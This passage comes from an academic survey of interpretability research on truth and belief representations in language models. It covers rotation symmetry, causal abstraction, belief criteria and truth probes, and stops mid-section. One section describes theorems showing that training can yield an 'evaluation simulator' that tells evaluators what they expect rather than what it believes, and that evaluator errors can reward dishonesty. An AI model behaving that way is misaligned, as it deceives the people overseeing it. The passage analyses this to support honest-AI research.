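One recent claim about location concerns verbalizable representations, which are internal states whose content a model can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues discussed these representations in July 2026. Anyone who claims to have found the vehicle that carries a particular content has to allow that other vehicles might pass the same tests.

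A network with two hidden units shows the simplest form of the problem. Its output is twice the first unit's activation plus the second's, so its outgoing weights are (2, 1). The input "Paris" produces the activation (5, 0), and "Rome" produces (0, 5). Rotating every activation by about 53 degrees turns (a, b) into (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b). Rotating the outgoing weights the same way gives (0.4, 2.2).

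| Input | Original activation | Output with weights (2, 1) | Rotated activation | Output with weights (0.4, 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (5, 0) | 10 | (3, 4) | 10 |
| Rome | (0, 5) | 5 | (−4, 3) | 5 |

The two networks give the same output for every input because rotating two vectors together leaves their dot product unchanged: w · h = (Rw) · (Rh), where h is the activation, w the outgoing weights and R the rotation. To build the second network, an engineer would also multiply the incoming weights by R, so that the network produces the rotated activations.

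In the original network, the first unit responds to Paris and not to Rome, so a researcher might well label it the Paris unit. In the rotated network, both units respond to both cities. The two networks always produce the same outputs, so researchers can't establish from the outputs that there is a Paris unit.

The direction for Paris survives the rotation, although its coordinates change from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8). The distance between the two activations stays at about 7.1. This is a reason to prefer directions or distances to single units as vehicles. But stretching the space can change the distances. If the engineer doubles the first number in each original activation and halves its outgoing weight, the activations become (10, 0) and (0, 5) and the weights become (1, 1). The outputs are still 10 and 5, but the distance grows to 11.2. So Laakso and Cottrell's measure can give different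 scores for networks that behave identically.

The rotation preserves the output only if no operation is applied to each unit separately between the two sets of weights. Many networks replace negative activations with zero, which would turn (−4, 3) into (0, 3) and give an output of 6.6 instead of 5. The individual units in such a layer are a special set of axes, so it makes more sense there to ask which unit carries the content. The residual stream has no such step, so apart from some details of how models rescale it, researchers have little reason to expect its individual numbers to mean anything.

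Several interpretations can also fit a single, unrotated network. This bears on the objection that the rotated network is a different network, and that the actual one might still have a single vehicle for each content. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions, such as "exactly one of the two inputs is true", and kept the networks small enough to search exhaustively. Several different subnetworks could reproduce the behaviour of the whole, and a single subnetwork often had several interpretations. When they started from an algorithm instead, more than one algorithm matched the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. It is hard to know how far these results carry over to large networks, which nobody can search in this way.

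In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues examined causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The experimenter finds an alignment map, a function that links the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, then replaces the part of an activation that supposedly holds one variable with the corresponding part from another input. The network passes if its output changes as the algorithm predicts.

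Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm if the map is unrestricted. They also tested language models with random, untrained weights on completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The models couldn't do the task. With sufficiently flexible maps, they still passed the test for the right algorithm 100 per cent of the time, because the knowledge was in the interpreter, as with Goedecke's mind-reader.

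The usual reply is to restrict the maps, most often to linear ones. This rules out the worst cases, but researchers then need a reason to think that networks encode information linearly. The success of linear maps isn't enough, since Ritchie and colleagues showed how easily a linear classifier finds information that a system doesn't use. Another reply is to require the map to generalise. Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), argue that we should study implementation in connection with generalisation and prediction. If a map still predicts the effects of interventions on inputs very different from those used to fit it, it's hard to dismiss as the experimenter's invention.

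Even these restrictions may leave several acceptable answers. Williams and colleagues discuss sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Depending on the settings, the same network yields a few broad features or many narrow ones, and researchers have no principled way to choose between them. Williams and colleagues suggest that there may be no single correct division, just as biologists can study an organ, a cell or a molecule without saying which is the real mechanism. Méloux and colleagues also allow that an explanation can be useful without being unique, provided it supports prediction and control. That standard is reasonable for someone who wants to edit or monitor a model. A philosopher who thinks that each content has exactly one vehicle would have to explain why one of the successful candidates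 is the right one.

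## Truth, belief and truth-tracking told apart

Researchers who find a direction that separates true statements from false ones sometimes conclude that the network believes the true ones. This assumes that whatever tracks the truth is a belief. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a football example in which truth, belief and truth-tracking differ. A referee has to decide whether a player is offside, and relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. This time they wrongly report that he is offside. The statement "The player is offside" is false because of where he is standing, but the referee believes it. The linesmen's reports still track the truth because they are usually right, and they would do so even if a machine produced them and nobody believed anything.

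A second referee has linesmen who are always right, but he thinks someone has bribed them, so he ignores their report and gets the decision wrong. He forms a false belief even though he has a perfect truth-tracking signal.

Language models add a complication because much of the text they process describes what other people believe. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) gives the example of telling a model that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is red. Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked what color the cup is. So an experimenter who finds an internal state that correlates with "blue" still has to work out whose belief it reflects.

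### When the fact changes and the activation does not

Rishi Sunak stopped being UK prime minister on 5 July 2024. A language model whose training ended in 2023 could receive the sentence "Rishi Sunak is the prime minister of the United Kingdom" on 4 July and again on 6 July.

1. The weights θ and the input x determine the activation: h = f(θ, x).
2. The weights and the input are the same on both days, so h is the same.
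3. The sentence is true on 4 July and false on 6 July.
4. If truth value were a function of the activation, v = g(h), the same h would give the same truth value on both days.
5. So truth value is not a function of the activation.

Every activation at every layer is the same on both days, so measuring more of the network would not help. Twin Earth showed that what a word refers to can differ while the network stays the same. Here the meaning stays the same too, and only the fact changes.

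The argument also works if we put the date into the sentence, which answers the objection that the sentence makes a different claim each day because "is" refers to the time of speaking. "Rishi Sunak is the prime minister on 6 July 2024" has one truth value, but that value depended on an election held after training ended. If his party had won, the sentence would presumably have been true, and the activation would have been the same.

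The argument does not apply to statements whose truth value could not have been different. "Seven is greater than two" is true whatever happens, so a network could in principle work out that it is true from the sentence alone.

A state can track truth over a limited range, so a claim that it does should specify a period as well as a subject. Suppose a probe scores 1,000 statements about who holds which office, half of them true, and gets 960 right when training ends. Over the next year, 40 of the true statements, all of which the probe had scored as true, become false. Its accuracy falls from 96 to 92 per cent although nothing in the network has changed. The probe tracked truth well for the earlier date and still does for most of the offices.

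Frozen weights do depend on earlier events. If someone else had become prime minister in 2022, the training text would have been different, and so would the weights and the activation. News from after training can reach the model only through its input, for example if a user mentions the election or the model searches the web. The activation can then change, but the same argument applies, because the user or the website may be wrong.

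None of this is evidence that the model lacks beliefs. A hiker who spent that week in the mountains without a phone would also have kept believing that Sunak was prime minister.

### Near neighbours of truth

To test a probe, researchers need statements whose truth value nobody disputes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that on these statements truth coincides with many other properties, such as being true and easy to check online, or being true and believed by most Westerners.

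A network's internal state may track how likely a sentence's wording is rather than whether the sentence is true. People often write "Lightning never strikes twice in the same place", which is false, and hardly ever write "Ouagadougou lies north of Accra", which is true. The state could also track common opinion, which is different from likely wording. Many people believe that bats are blind, so a state that tracks common opinion would treat "Bats lack the power of sight" as true even though the wording is rare.

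A statement can also fit its context without being true, as most sentences in a novel do. *When Context Misleads* (2026) trained linear probes on a Dutch version of GPT-2, an early language model, to distinguish four conditions that differed in how coherent the text was. The best accuracy was 71.88 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The model's activations for text that only seemed coherent were closer to those for coherent text than to those for incoherent text.

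A detector may also pick up the answer the model is about to give. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions, which the model gives after writing out its reasoning. An attention probe, which can combine activations from many tokens, reached 87.98 per cent accuracy, compared with 31.85 per cent for a linear probe. The same kind of attention probe trained on random labels did no better than chance, so the successful one was probably reading information already in the activations. But the model's answer can be wrong, and a model told to lie may give an answer that it does not take to be true.

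To rule out these alternatives, researchers need statements on which each of them disagrees with truth. Instructing a model to lie about lightning would separate three of them from truth. Lightning can strike the same place twice, but familiar wording and common opinion both favour "never strikes twice", and the answer the model is about to give depends on the instruction.

### The N400 as a hard case

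Neuroscientists faced the same difficulty with a brain response called the N400, a negative change in scalp voltage about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. It is larger when the word fits the sentence poorly, as "socks" does in "He spread the warm bread with socks".

In 1983, Ira Fischler and colleagues recorded the response while people read simple sentences and judged whether they were true. Their materials had this pattern:

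| Sentence | Truth value | Are the two nouns related? | N400 to the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robin is a bird | true | yes | smaller |
| A robin is a vehicle | false | no | larger |
| A robin is not a bird | false | yes | smaller |
| A robin is not a vehicle | true | no | larger |

The negated sentences show that the N400 followed the relation between "robin" and the last word and was unaffected by "not". The first two rows alone would make it look like a signal of falsehood. The readers could still judge the negated sentences correctly, so the N400 did not determine their judgement.

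The negated sentences are odd, though. People rarely say that a robin is not a vehicle, because nobody would have thought it was. In a 2008 study, Mante Nieuwland and Gina Kuperberg tested whether this oddness explained the result. Some of their negated sentences were natural things to say, such as "In moderation, drinking red wine isn't bad", which they compared with the same sentence ending in "good". Others had no obvious point, such as "A baby bunny's fur isn't very hard", compared with "soft". In the natural sentences, the N400 was larger for the word that made the sentence false, as in sentences without negation. In the unnatural ones, responses were similar whether the word made the sentence true or false.

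So the N400 can follow truth even when a sentence contains a negation, or at least follow what readers take to be true. In 2004, Peter Hagoort and colleagues had Dutch people read that Dutch trains were yellow, white or sour. The trains were yellow, and "white" produced about as large an N400 as "sour", though the idea of a white train makes sense. If the railway had repainted the trains white overnight, a passenger who hadn't heard would presumably have shown the same response to "white" the next morning, even though the sentence was now true.

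Later results are mixed. In 2016, Nieuwland used sentences such as "Few gardeners plant their flowers during the winter". Words that made a sentence true produced a smaller N400 in sentences with "most" but not, overall, in sentences with "few". The effect of truth became more similar for the two quantifiers as the last word became more predictable. In 2020, Bilge Palaz and colleagues reported that the N400 was insensitive to "not" even when the negation was informative.

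The N400 most plausibly reflects how well the reader's knowledge and the sentence so far have prepared her for the next word. When a negation shapes what she expects, the response depends on what she takes to be true. Otherwise it depends on how closely the words are associated. Allyson Ettinger found a similar pattern in 2020 in the predictions of BERT, an early language model. For simple sentences like Fischler's, BERT gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one in every affirmative case and in none of the negated ones, but it did much better with negations that were natural in context.

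### Conditions for calling a state a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal state a belief. Each comes in degrees, and a network could fail any of them:

- Accuracy requires the state to be right about most things the model should know, such as capital cities. If a probe's readings on these were near chance, the state would fail.
- Coherence requires its readings to fit together. If it gave "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9 and "Paris is not in France" 0.8, it would fail. It would also fail if it treated "The cup is to the right of the dog" differently from "The dog is to the left of the cup".
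- Uniformity requires the same method of decoding to work across subjects. A state would fail if researchers learned to read it on statements about cities and the same method gave reversed answers on statements about numbers.
- Use requires the model to rely on the state in producing its output. Suppose experimenters push the activation for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model still recommends an umbrella over a newspaper in the rain, that counts against use.

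Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy among their criteria for belief because beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform so well, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't explain that. They compare this to Davidson's principle that an interpreter must assume a speaker is mostly right about obvious things. Their test for belief therefore requires some truth-tracking, although any single belief may be false. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but thought this much harder to test. However, a model trained on carefully chosen falsehoods could fail the accuracy criterion even if it believed all of them, and they concede that reasonableness might be the better standard in that case.

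Coherence is useful because experimenters can test it without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Coherence alone is too weak to show that a state tracks the truth, because a state that tracked what would be true if France had ceded Paris to Belgium would also be perfectly coherent.

Uniformity is the least convincing condition for belief, because it depends on the available methods and is partly meant to make the state useful to researchers. A network could take statements about cities to be true in one way and statements about numbers in another. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a network would have beliefs in some sense, but without one belief-like representation that covers both subjects.

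The condition of use is hard to test because what a system does depends on its aims as well as its beliefs. A liar needs true beliefs as much as an honest speaker does, but says different things.

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested all four conditions with linear probes. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing activations along a probe's direction reliably changed their behavior. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects, and results were especially good for individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer.

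Coherence also matters when someone disputes a claim. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, imagine a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Norway less stable. To measure a belief's stability, they take the other statements the model doesn't reject and calculate the proportion that leave the belief's probability above a threshold. Stability was typically 0.88 for statements about cities, meaning that 88 of every 100 such statements left the belief above the threshold, and 0.71 for medical statements. They tested 12 models on three subjects, and in 83.3 per cent of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs shifted more under repeated challenges from a user than equally probable but more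 stable ones.

This is good evidence that the measure picks up something that matters to behaviour. But the probes were trained on labels for whether statements were true. When a probe scores a false statement as true, the model may have a false belief, or the error may be in the probe.

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, define beliefs by their role in guiding behaviour, which avoids the need for truth labels. For example, they told models that according to an encyclopedia the capital of France was New York, then copied activations from the model's reasoning into a separate run and counted how often that run produced "Paris" or "New York". The city that appeared more often predicted the model's final answer. Amplifying a chosen candidate steered the answer in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent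 of cases. However, a state that stands for Paris is not in itself a belief that Paris is the capital of France, since a city can't be true or false. We would also expect these results if the activations held the answer the model was about to give.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) starts from behaviour alone. It argues that if a model acts as though it has a belief, a single number for the strength of that belief should predict its answers to many different questions. An internal state that matched this number would be a stronger candidate for the belief than one that predicted only a single answer.

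### Harding's conditions for representation

A state may represent something, such as grammatical number, without being a belief. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property of a model's inputs. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

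Harding gives the example of a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model has mistaken the noun "waltzes" for a verb. On Harding's account, this means that the activation leads later layers to process the sentence as they would if "waltzes" were a verb. Her tests remove the information to see whether the model relied on it, and alter or correct it to see whether a misrepresentation explains the mistake.

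As with brain decoding, the first condition isn't enough by itself. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age but don't represent it.

The third condition is the most disputed. Harding includes it because researchers want to explain failures as well as successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts something close to her first two conditions but rejects this one, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. It also objects to defining representation relative to a task. Herrmann and Levinstein find the condition redundant for truth, since any state that marks statements as true or false can mark one wrongly.

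That is right, but it doesn't explain what makes the mark wrong. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* points out that a model which correctly predicts the next token seems to be doing well by its own standards, even if the text is false. Harding judges the state by the model's task. If the task is to answer questions about the present government, the activation for the sentence about Sunak misrepresents it after 5 July 2024, because it leads the model to treat a false sentence as true. This can happen without any malfunction inside the network. She notes that some theorists would deny that such cases are misrepresentations.

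### Whether training can guarantee honest answers

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how to train an AI system to report what it knows, even about things its developers can't observe. They called this problem eliciting latent knowledge. Friedl and colleagues prove that a large class of training methods cannot guarantee a solution.

Their definitions follow the distinction between truth and belief. An answer y to a question about Y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if no other value is more probable according to the system's own model of the world, given its observations o:

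Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o) for every other value y′.

The first referee's call was honest but not truthful. One proof shows that honesty and truthfulness coincide in suitable environments for a sufficiently capable system that observes enough to settle the question, so rewarding true answers may seem enough to produce honesty.

Suppose an engineer trains a system to say whether pieces of code are correct, and her own verdict is right for every piece used in training. The system can then get a perfect training score either by reporting whether the code is correct or by predicting what the engineer would say. Friedl and colleagues call a system that does the latter an evaluation simulator. The two strategies give different answers only when the system is later given code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. An honest system that has noticed the bug reports it, while the simulator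 says the code is correct.

The theorem generalises this case. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method does not favour any one system over another if both perform optimally in training. Then the method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. This follows because rewarding the truth and rewarding agreement with the evaluator favour the same behaviour throughout training, so a system that aims to agree with the evaluator also performs optimally, and nothing in the method rules it out.

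The word "may" limits the result. The theorem does not say that training will produce a simulator, or how probable that is. It rules out only certainty, and is in effect a precise version of the familiar point that a finite set of observations fits more than one hypothesis. How often real training leads to simulators is an empirical question. The theorem also depends on several assumptions and definitions:

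| Assumption or definition | What relaxing it would change |
|---|---|
| Training is indifferent between systems that perform optimally | The theorem would no longer apply if the method reliably favoured honest systems, for example by inspecting their internal states |
| The evaluator would make mistakes outside training | With an evaluator who is right everywhere, the simulator would always give true answers |
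| The evaluator makes no mistakes in training | The outcome gets worse if the system can learn to predict the mistakes; unpredictable ones may still leave honesty as the best strategy |
| System and developers divide the world into the same variables, and each question clearly refers to one | It may be unclear what an honest answer would be |
| The system is never wrong about what it observes | Its probabilities might not be well defined, so honesty would need another definition |
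| An honest answer gives the single most probable value | Honest reports of probabilities or averages would need a different definition |

A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes in training, every optimal system is dishonest, because repeating those mistakes earns more reward than correcting them. This theorem needs further technical assumptions, including that the system's answers affect nothing except its reward.

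Of these assumptions, interpretability research could most plausibly change the first. Developers who could recognise a belief state might reward a system only when its answers matched that state. But if they found the state by training a probe on the engineer's verdicts, the same ambiguity would return, because a direction for "this code is correct" and a direction for "the engineer would call this code correct" would produce the same labels on those examples.

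## Probes that separate true from false statements

Most researchers since 2022 have trained truth probes on very simple statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", to avoid training on an evaluator's mistakes. But a direction that separates the true statements from the false ones may track something that usually accompanies truth, rather than truth itself.

### Fitting a truth direction

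The simplest method subtracts one average from another. If μ₊ is the mean activation for the true statements and μ₋ the mean for the false ones, the truth direction is

w = μ₊ − μ₋.

In the invented example used to introduce linear probes, the two true statements about Paris and Rome had the activations (3, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 2), and the two false ones had (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2).

1. The mean of the two true statements is (1.5, 1.5, 1.5).
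2. The mean of the two false statements is (0.5, 0.5, 1.5).
3. Subtracting gives w = (1, 1, 0).
4. The midpoint between the means is (1, 1, 1.5), where w · h is 2. The probe's score is therefore w · h − 2.

This is the same probe as before. It doesn't use the third number, which depends on the city, because that number's average is the same in both groups. If the true statements had all been about Paris and the false ones about Rome, the averages would have differed, and the probe would partly have measured the city.

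A logistic probe turns the score into a probability:

p(true) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The logistic function turns a score of 1 into a probability of 0.73. Doubling w and b raises that probability to 0.88 without changing any classification, so it isn't necessarily the model's own confidence. Logistic probes can separate groups that the difference of means separates badly, but they can also more easily fit accidental differences between the groups.

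In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues found a way to fit a probe without truth labels. They took a question, added "yes" to one copy and "no" to the other, and recorded an activation for each. The probe assigns a probability of truth to each copy, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the average of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would also make this term zero. The second term prevents this, because 0.5 and 0.5 give a total loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01. But 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01, so minimizing the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". The loss can also be low for a probe that detects some other property that exactly one answer in each pair has, such as being the popular answer. Burns and colleagues removed the most obvious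 such property, the word "yes" or "no" itself, by subtracting the average activation separately for the "yes" statements and the "no" statements. Their probe was on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

Other early work used statements labeled true or false. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell them apart from a language model's activations. *The Geometry of Truth*, published the same year by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, used statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They found that a linear probe could separate the true statements from the false ones, and that a probe trained on one topic often worked on another.

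### Negation and the choice of layer

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers on the same kinds of statement with "not" added, and the classifiers failed. Their paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, made negation a standard test for truth probes, much as Fischler's sentences about robins had done for the N400.

Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed an explanation in *Truth Is Universal* (2024). On their model, two directions contribute to the activation:

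h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P.

Here μ is an average activation, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction, t_G, separates true from false in both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-dependent direction, t_P, also separates them, but true and false switch sides when the statement is negated.

The model predicts when a probe trained only on affirmative statements will fail:

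1. The difference of means for affirmative statements is w = 2(t_G + t_P).
2. Going from a false negated statement to a true one changes the activation by 2(t_G − t_P).
3. The score therefore changes by 4(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).
4. If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe ranks the negated statements correctly. If t_P is longer, it ranks them the wrong way round.

In an invented example, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2) at an early layer, and they are (2, 0) and (0, 1) at a later one. Taking μ as zero and halving w for convenience gives these scores:

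| Statement | Truth value | Early activation | Score with w = (1, 2) | Later activation | Score with w = (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 2) | 5 | (2, 1) | 5 |
| Paris is in Italy | false | (−1, −2) | −5 | (−2, −1) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Italy | true | (1, −2) | −3 | (2, −1) | 3 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 2) | 3 | (−2, 1) | −3 |

A probe trained on all four statements would recover t_G at both layers.

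Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this kind of reversal in a real network. They trained a separate logistic probe at every layer of two Llama and two Gemma models, each with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each residual-stream vector. They measured the activation at the final full stop and scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means the ranking is exactly reversed.

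From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Its AUROC rose in the middle layers, and after that the probe worked well on both kinds. Ranking statements backwards so consistently takes as much information as ranking them correctly, so the early layers held information relevant to whether the statements were true.

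The strengths of the two directions changed across layers as predicted. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues suggest that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the processing rather than a lasting feature of how models represent truth.

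They also suggest that probes at early layers pick up surface features such as the polarity of the sentence, but this seems too dismissive. The product τp is 1 whenever the city and the country belong together, whether or not the sentence contains "not". A network can't get this from the sentence's grammar, because it needs information about Paris and France. More plausibly, the early layers have retrieved the association between the two names but have not yet combined it with the negation.

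### Counting, arithmetic and instructions

Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work it takes to check a statement. They used between 1,000 and 2,000 statements for each of nine tasks, half of them true:

| Task | Example | Where the task's own truth direction appeared |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | early to middle layers |
| One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | early to middle layers |
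| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | early to middle layers |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | early to middle layers |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | late layers |
| Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: (six cities) | late layers |
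| One, two or three arithmetic operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. | late layers |

(The examples are slightly shortened.) Counting over two cities resembles the simple facts, probably because the model can just check whether both cities are in the country. Performance fell sharply with three cities and changed little with a fourth and fifth. A probe trained and tested on lists of five cities reached an AUROC of 0.82. A probe trained on lists of two reached only 0.57 on lists of five, so it had not learned the direction that separated true from false statements about the longer lists.

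Probes were similarly limited on arithmetic. They worked well on sums with one operation, but probes trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three. At layer 25, the truth direction accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in activations for single facts and 29 per cent for pairs of facts, but only about 1 per cent for the double count and 0.5 per cent for sums with three operations.

These failures may reflect the limits of small models more than those of truth directions. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' answers, so a model may not have determined whether a hard sum was correct, which would leave the probe nothing to detect. The harder statements were also longer, and their truth values could be represented at another token or in a form that a linear probe can't read. But a missing truth value can't fully explain the result for five cities, since the probe trained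 on those statements did fairly well.

The researchers then put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the simple facts, the truth directions found with these instructions were almost perpendicular to those found without them. The instructions also improved transfer. Without them, a probe trained on sums with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple facts at layer 25, and one trained on sums with two operations did poorly. With them, the first probe's average rose to 1.0 and the second's to 0.96. In the Gemma models, the improvement was clearer for probes trained on counting than for those trained on arithmetic.

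Control experiments help explain this. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. But when the prompt kept the question and left out the word "Answer", the directions were close to those found without instructions. A meaningless opening, "Green table running bright", followed by the statement and "Answer:", changed the directions somewhat but did not improve transfer. The effect therefore needed both the question and the cue to answer it. After the cue, the model is about to answer, so the probe may be detecting the upcoming answer, which would have a similar form whether the question was about a city or a sum.

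Yuntai Bao and colleagues reported in 2025 that truth directions transferred well to simple logical transformations of statements but less well to sets of general-knowledge questions, such as TriviaQA. Poulis and colleagues point out that those questions differ in subject, clarity and difficulty all at once, and their own results suggest that difficulty is probably part of the explanation.

Zhuofan Josh Ying and colleagues proposed in 2026 that models encode truth in directions of varying generality, some suited to one kind of truth and others to many. They compared empirical, logical and fictional truths, and found that the kind of truth could limit how far a probe generalised. For example, "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true in the stories but false as a claim about London. A single direction could score it correctly in both senses only if the activation also reflected which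 sense was relevant.

Context can also change a probe's output. In 2025, Stefan Schouten and colleagues showed that adding a premise before a statement can shift the statement's score along a truth direction. For example, the score for "Paris is in France" might fall after a model reads that France has ceded Paris to Belgium, even though Paris is still in France. A person who believed the premise would also change her mind, so this sensitivity is consistent with the direction representing a belief state, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use the probe to detect truth.

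### Statements the model knows nothing about

The probes described so far sort every statement into true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, reject this practice, along with two others. They identify three assumptions:

- Earlier probes treat truth and falsehood as opposite ends of one axis. But a model that learned nothing about Bissau may support neither "Bissau is in Congo" nor its negation.
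- They treat people's labels as a guide to what the model knows. Any map shows that Bissau is not in Congo, but the model may have learned something else.
- They usually take the activation at the last token. "The city of Riga is in Latvia." becomes true at "Latvia", and the model need not carry that information forward to the full stop.

Their own probe, sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), has three linear detectors: one for true, one for false and one for neither. Each treats a statement as a bag of token activations. Training the detector for "true" takes three steps:

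1. Fit a linear classifier to whole bags, on the assumption that every true statement contains at least one token with the relevant signal and no other statement contains any.
2. Keep as positive examples only the highest-scoring tokens in the true statements, and only from the part that settles the truth value, such as "Latvia".
3. Fit a new linear classifier to the individual tokens with these labels.

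The same procedure produces the other two detectors. A final step rescales their scores to z_T, z_F and z_N and turns them into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_T) + e^(z_F) + e^(z_N)).

Scores of 2, 0 and 1 would give 0.67 for true, 0.09 for false and 0.24 for neither. Conformal prediction then uses more labelled examples to choose a set of answers that contains the correct label with at least a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. A set containing only "true" is a confident result, and a set containing both "true" and "neither" is an uncertain one. This addresses the problem of uncalibrated scores, but the guarantee concerns the researchers' labels, so it doesn't show that the probe matches what the model represents as true.

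Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Besides true and false statements, they included a third class with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Binary probes often confidently classified these as true or false, even when conformal prediction allowed them to abstain. When asked directly, the models tended to favour one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for instance, chose "false" too often.

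Two changes contributed to the improvement. An ordinary three-class probe did about as well as sAwMIL at the last token, so the extra class probably accounts for much of the gain there. When the experimenters scored every token, the ordinary probe became less accurate and sAwMIL did not. Probes trained on the last token can confidently classify words like "the" and "city" as true or false before the sentence contains a claim.

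Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models do not encode truth and falsehood as opposites, because the detectors for "true" and "false" did not point in exactly opposite directions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since the same result can occur when truth and falsehood lie on a single axis. Suppose one number in an activation represents truth, from −1 to 1, and another represents whether the names are familiar. True statements are at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and statements with invented names at (0, −1). Subtracting the mean of the other two classes from each of the first two points gives (1.5, 1) as the direction for "true" and (−1.5, 1) as the direction for "false". Their cosine similarity is about −0.38, not the −1 of exact opposites, because both detectors also have to exclude invented names, which pulls their directions towards each other.

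A statement about a real but obscure village may be true, yet it belongs in the third class, "neither", if the model has learned nothing about the village. The label describes what the model has learned, and the statement may still have a truth value. The detector may also be responding only to unfamiliar names, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for statements about things a model hasn't learned.

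### Wording as a rival explanation

A probe can succeed because the words of the statements predict their labels. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far this goes by training classifiers on Marks and Tegmark's statements without any language model. The classifiers used only single words, pairs of words and short strings of letters. Garg then calculated how much of the remaining room for improvement a probe had covered:

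U = (A − F) / (C − F),

where A is the probe's accuracy, F the accuracy from wording alone and C the best possible accuracy, taken as 1.

On most of the datasets, wording alone predicted truth at close to chance. On statements that one number was larger or smaller than another, it scored 0.99 and 0.97, presumably because a large first number is a good clue to whether the statement is true. A high score within either of those two datasets is therefore almost no evidence that a probe has found truth.

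Transfer to another dataset is a better test, since clues in one set of statements may not help with another. Garg compared the wording classifiers with the published difference-of-means probes for two sizes of Llama 2:

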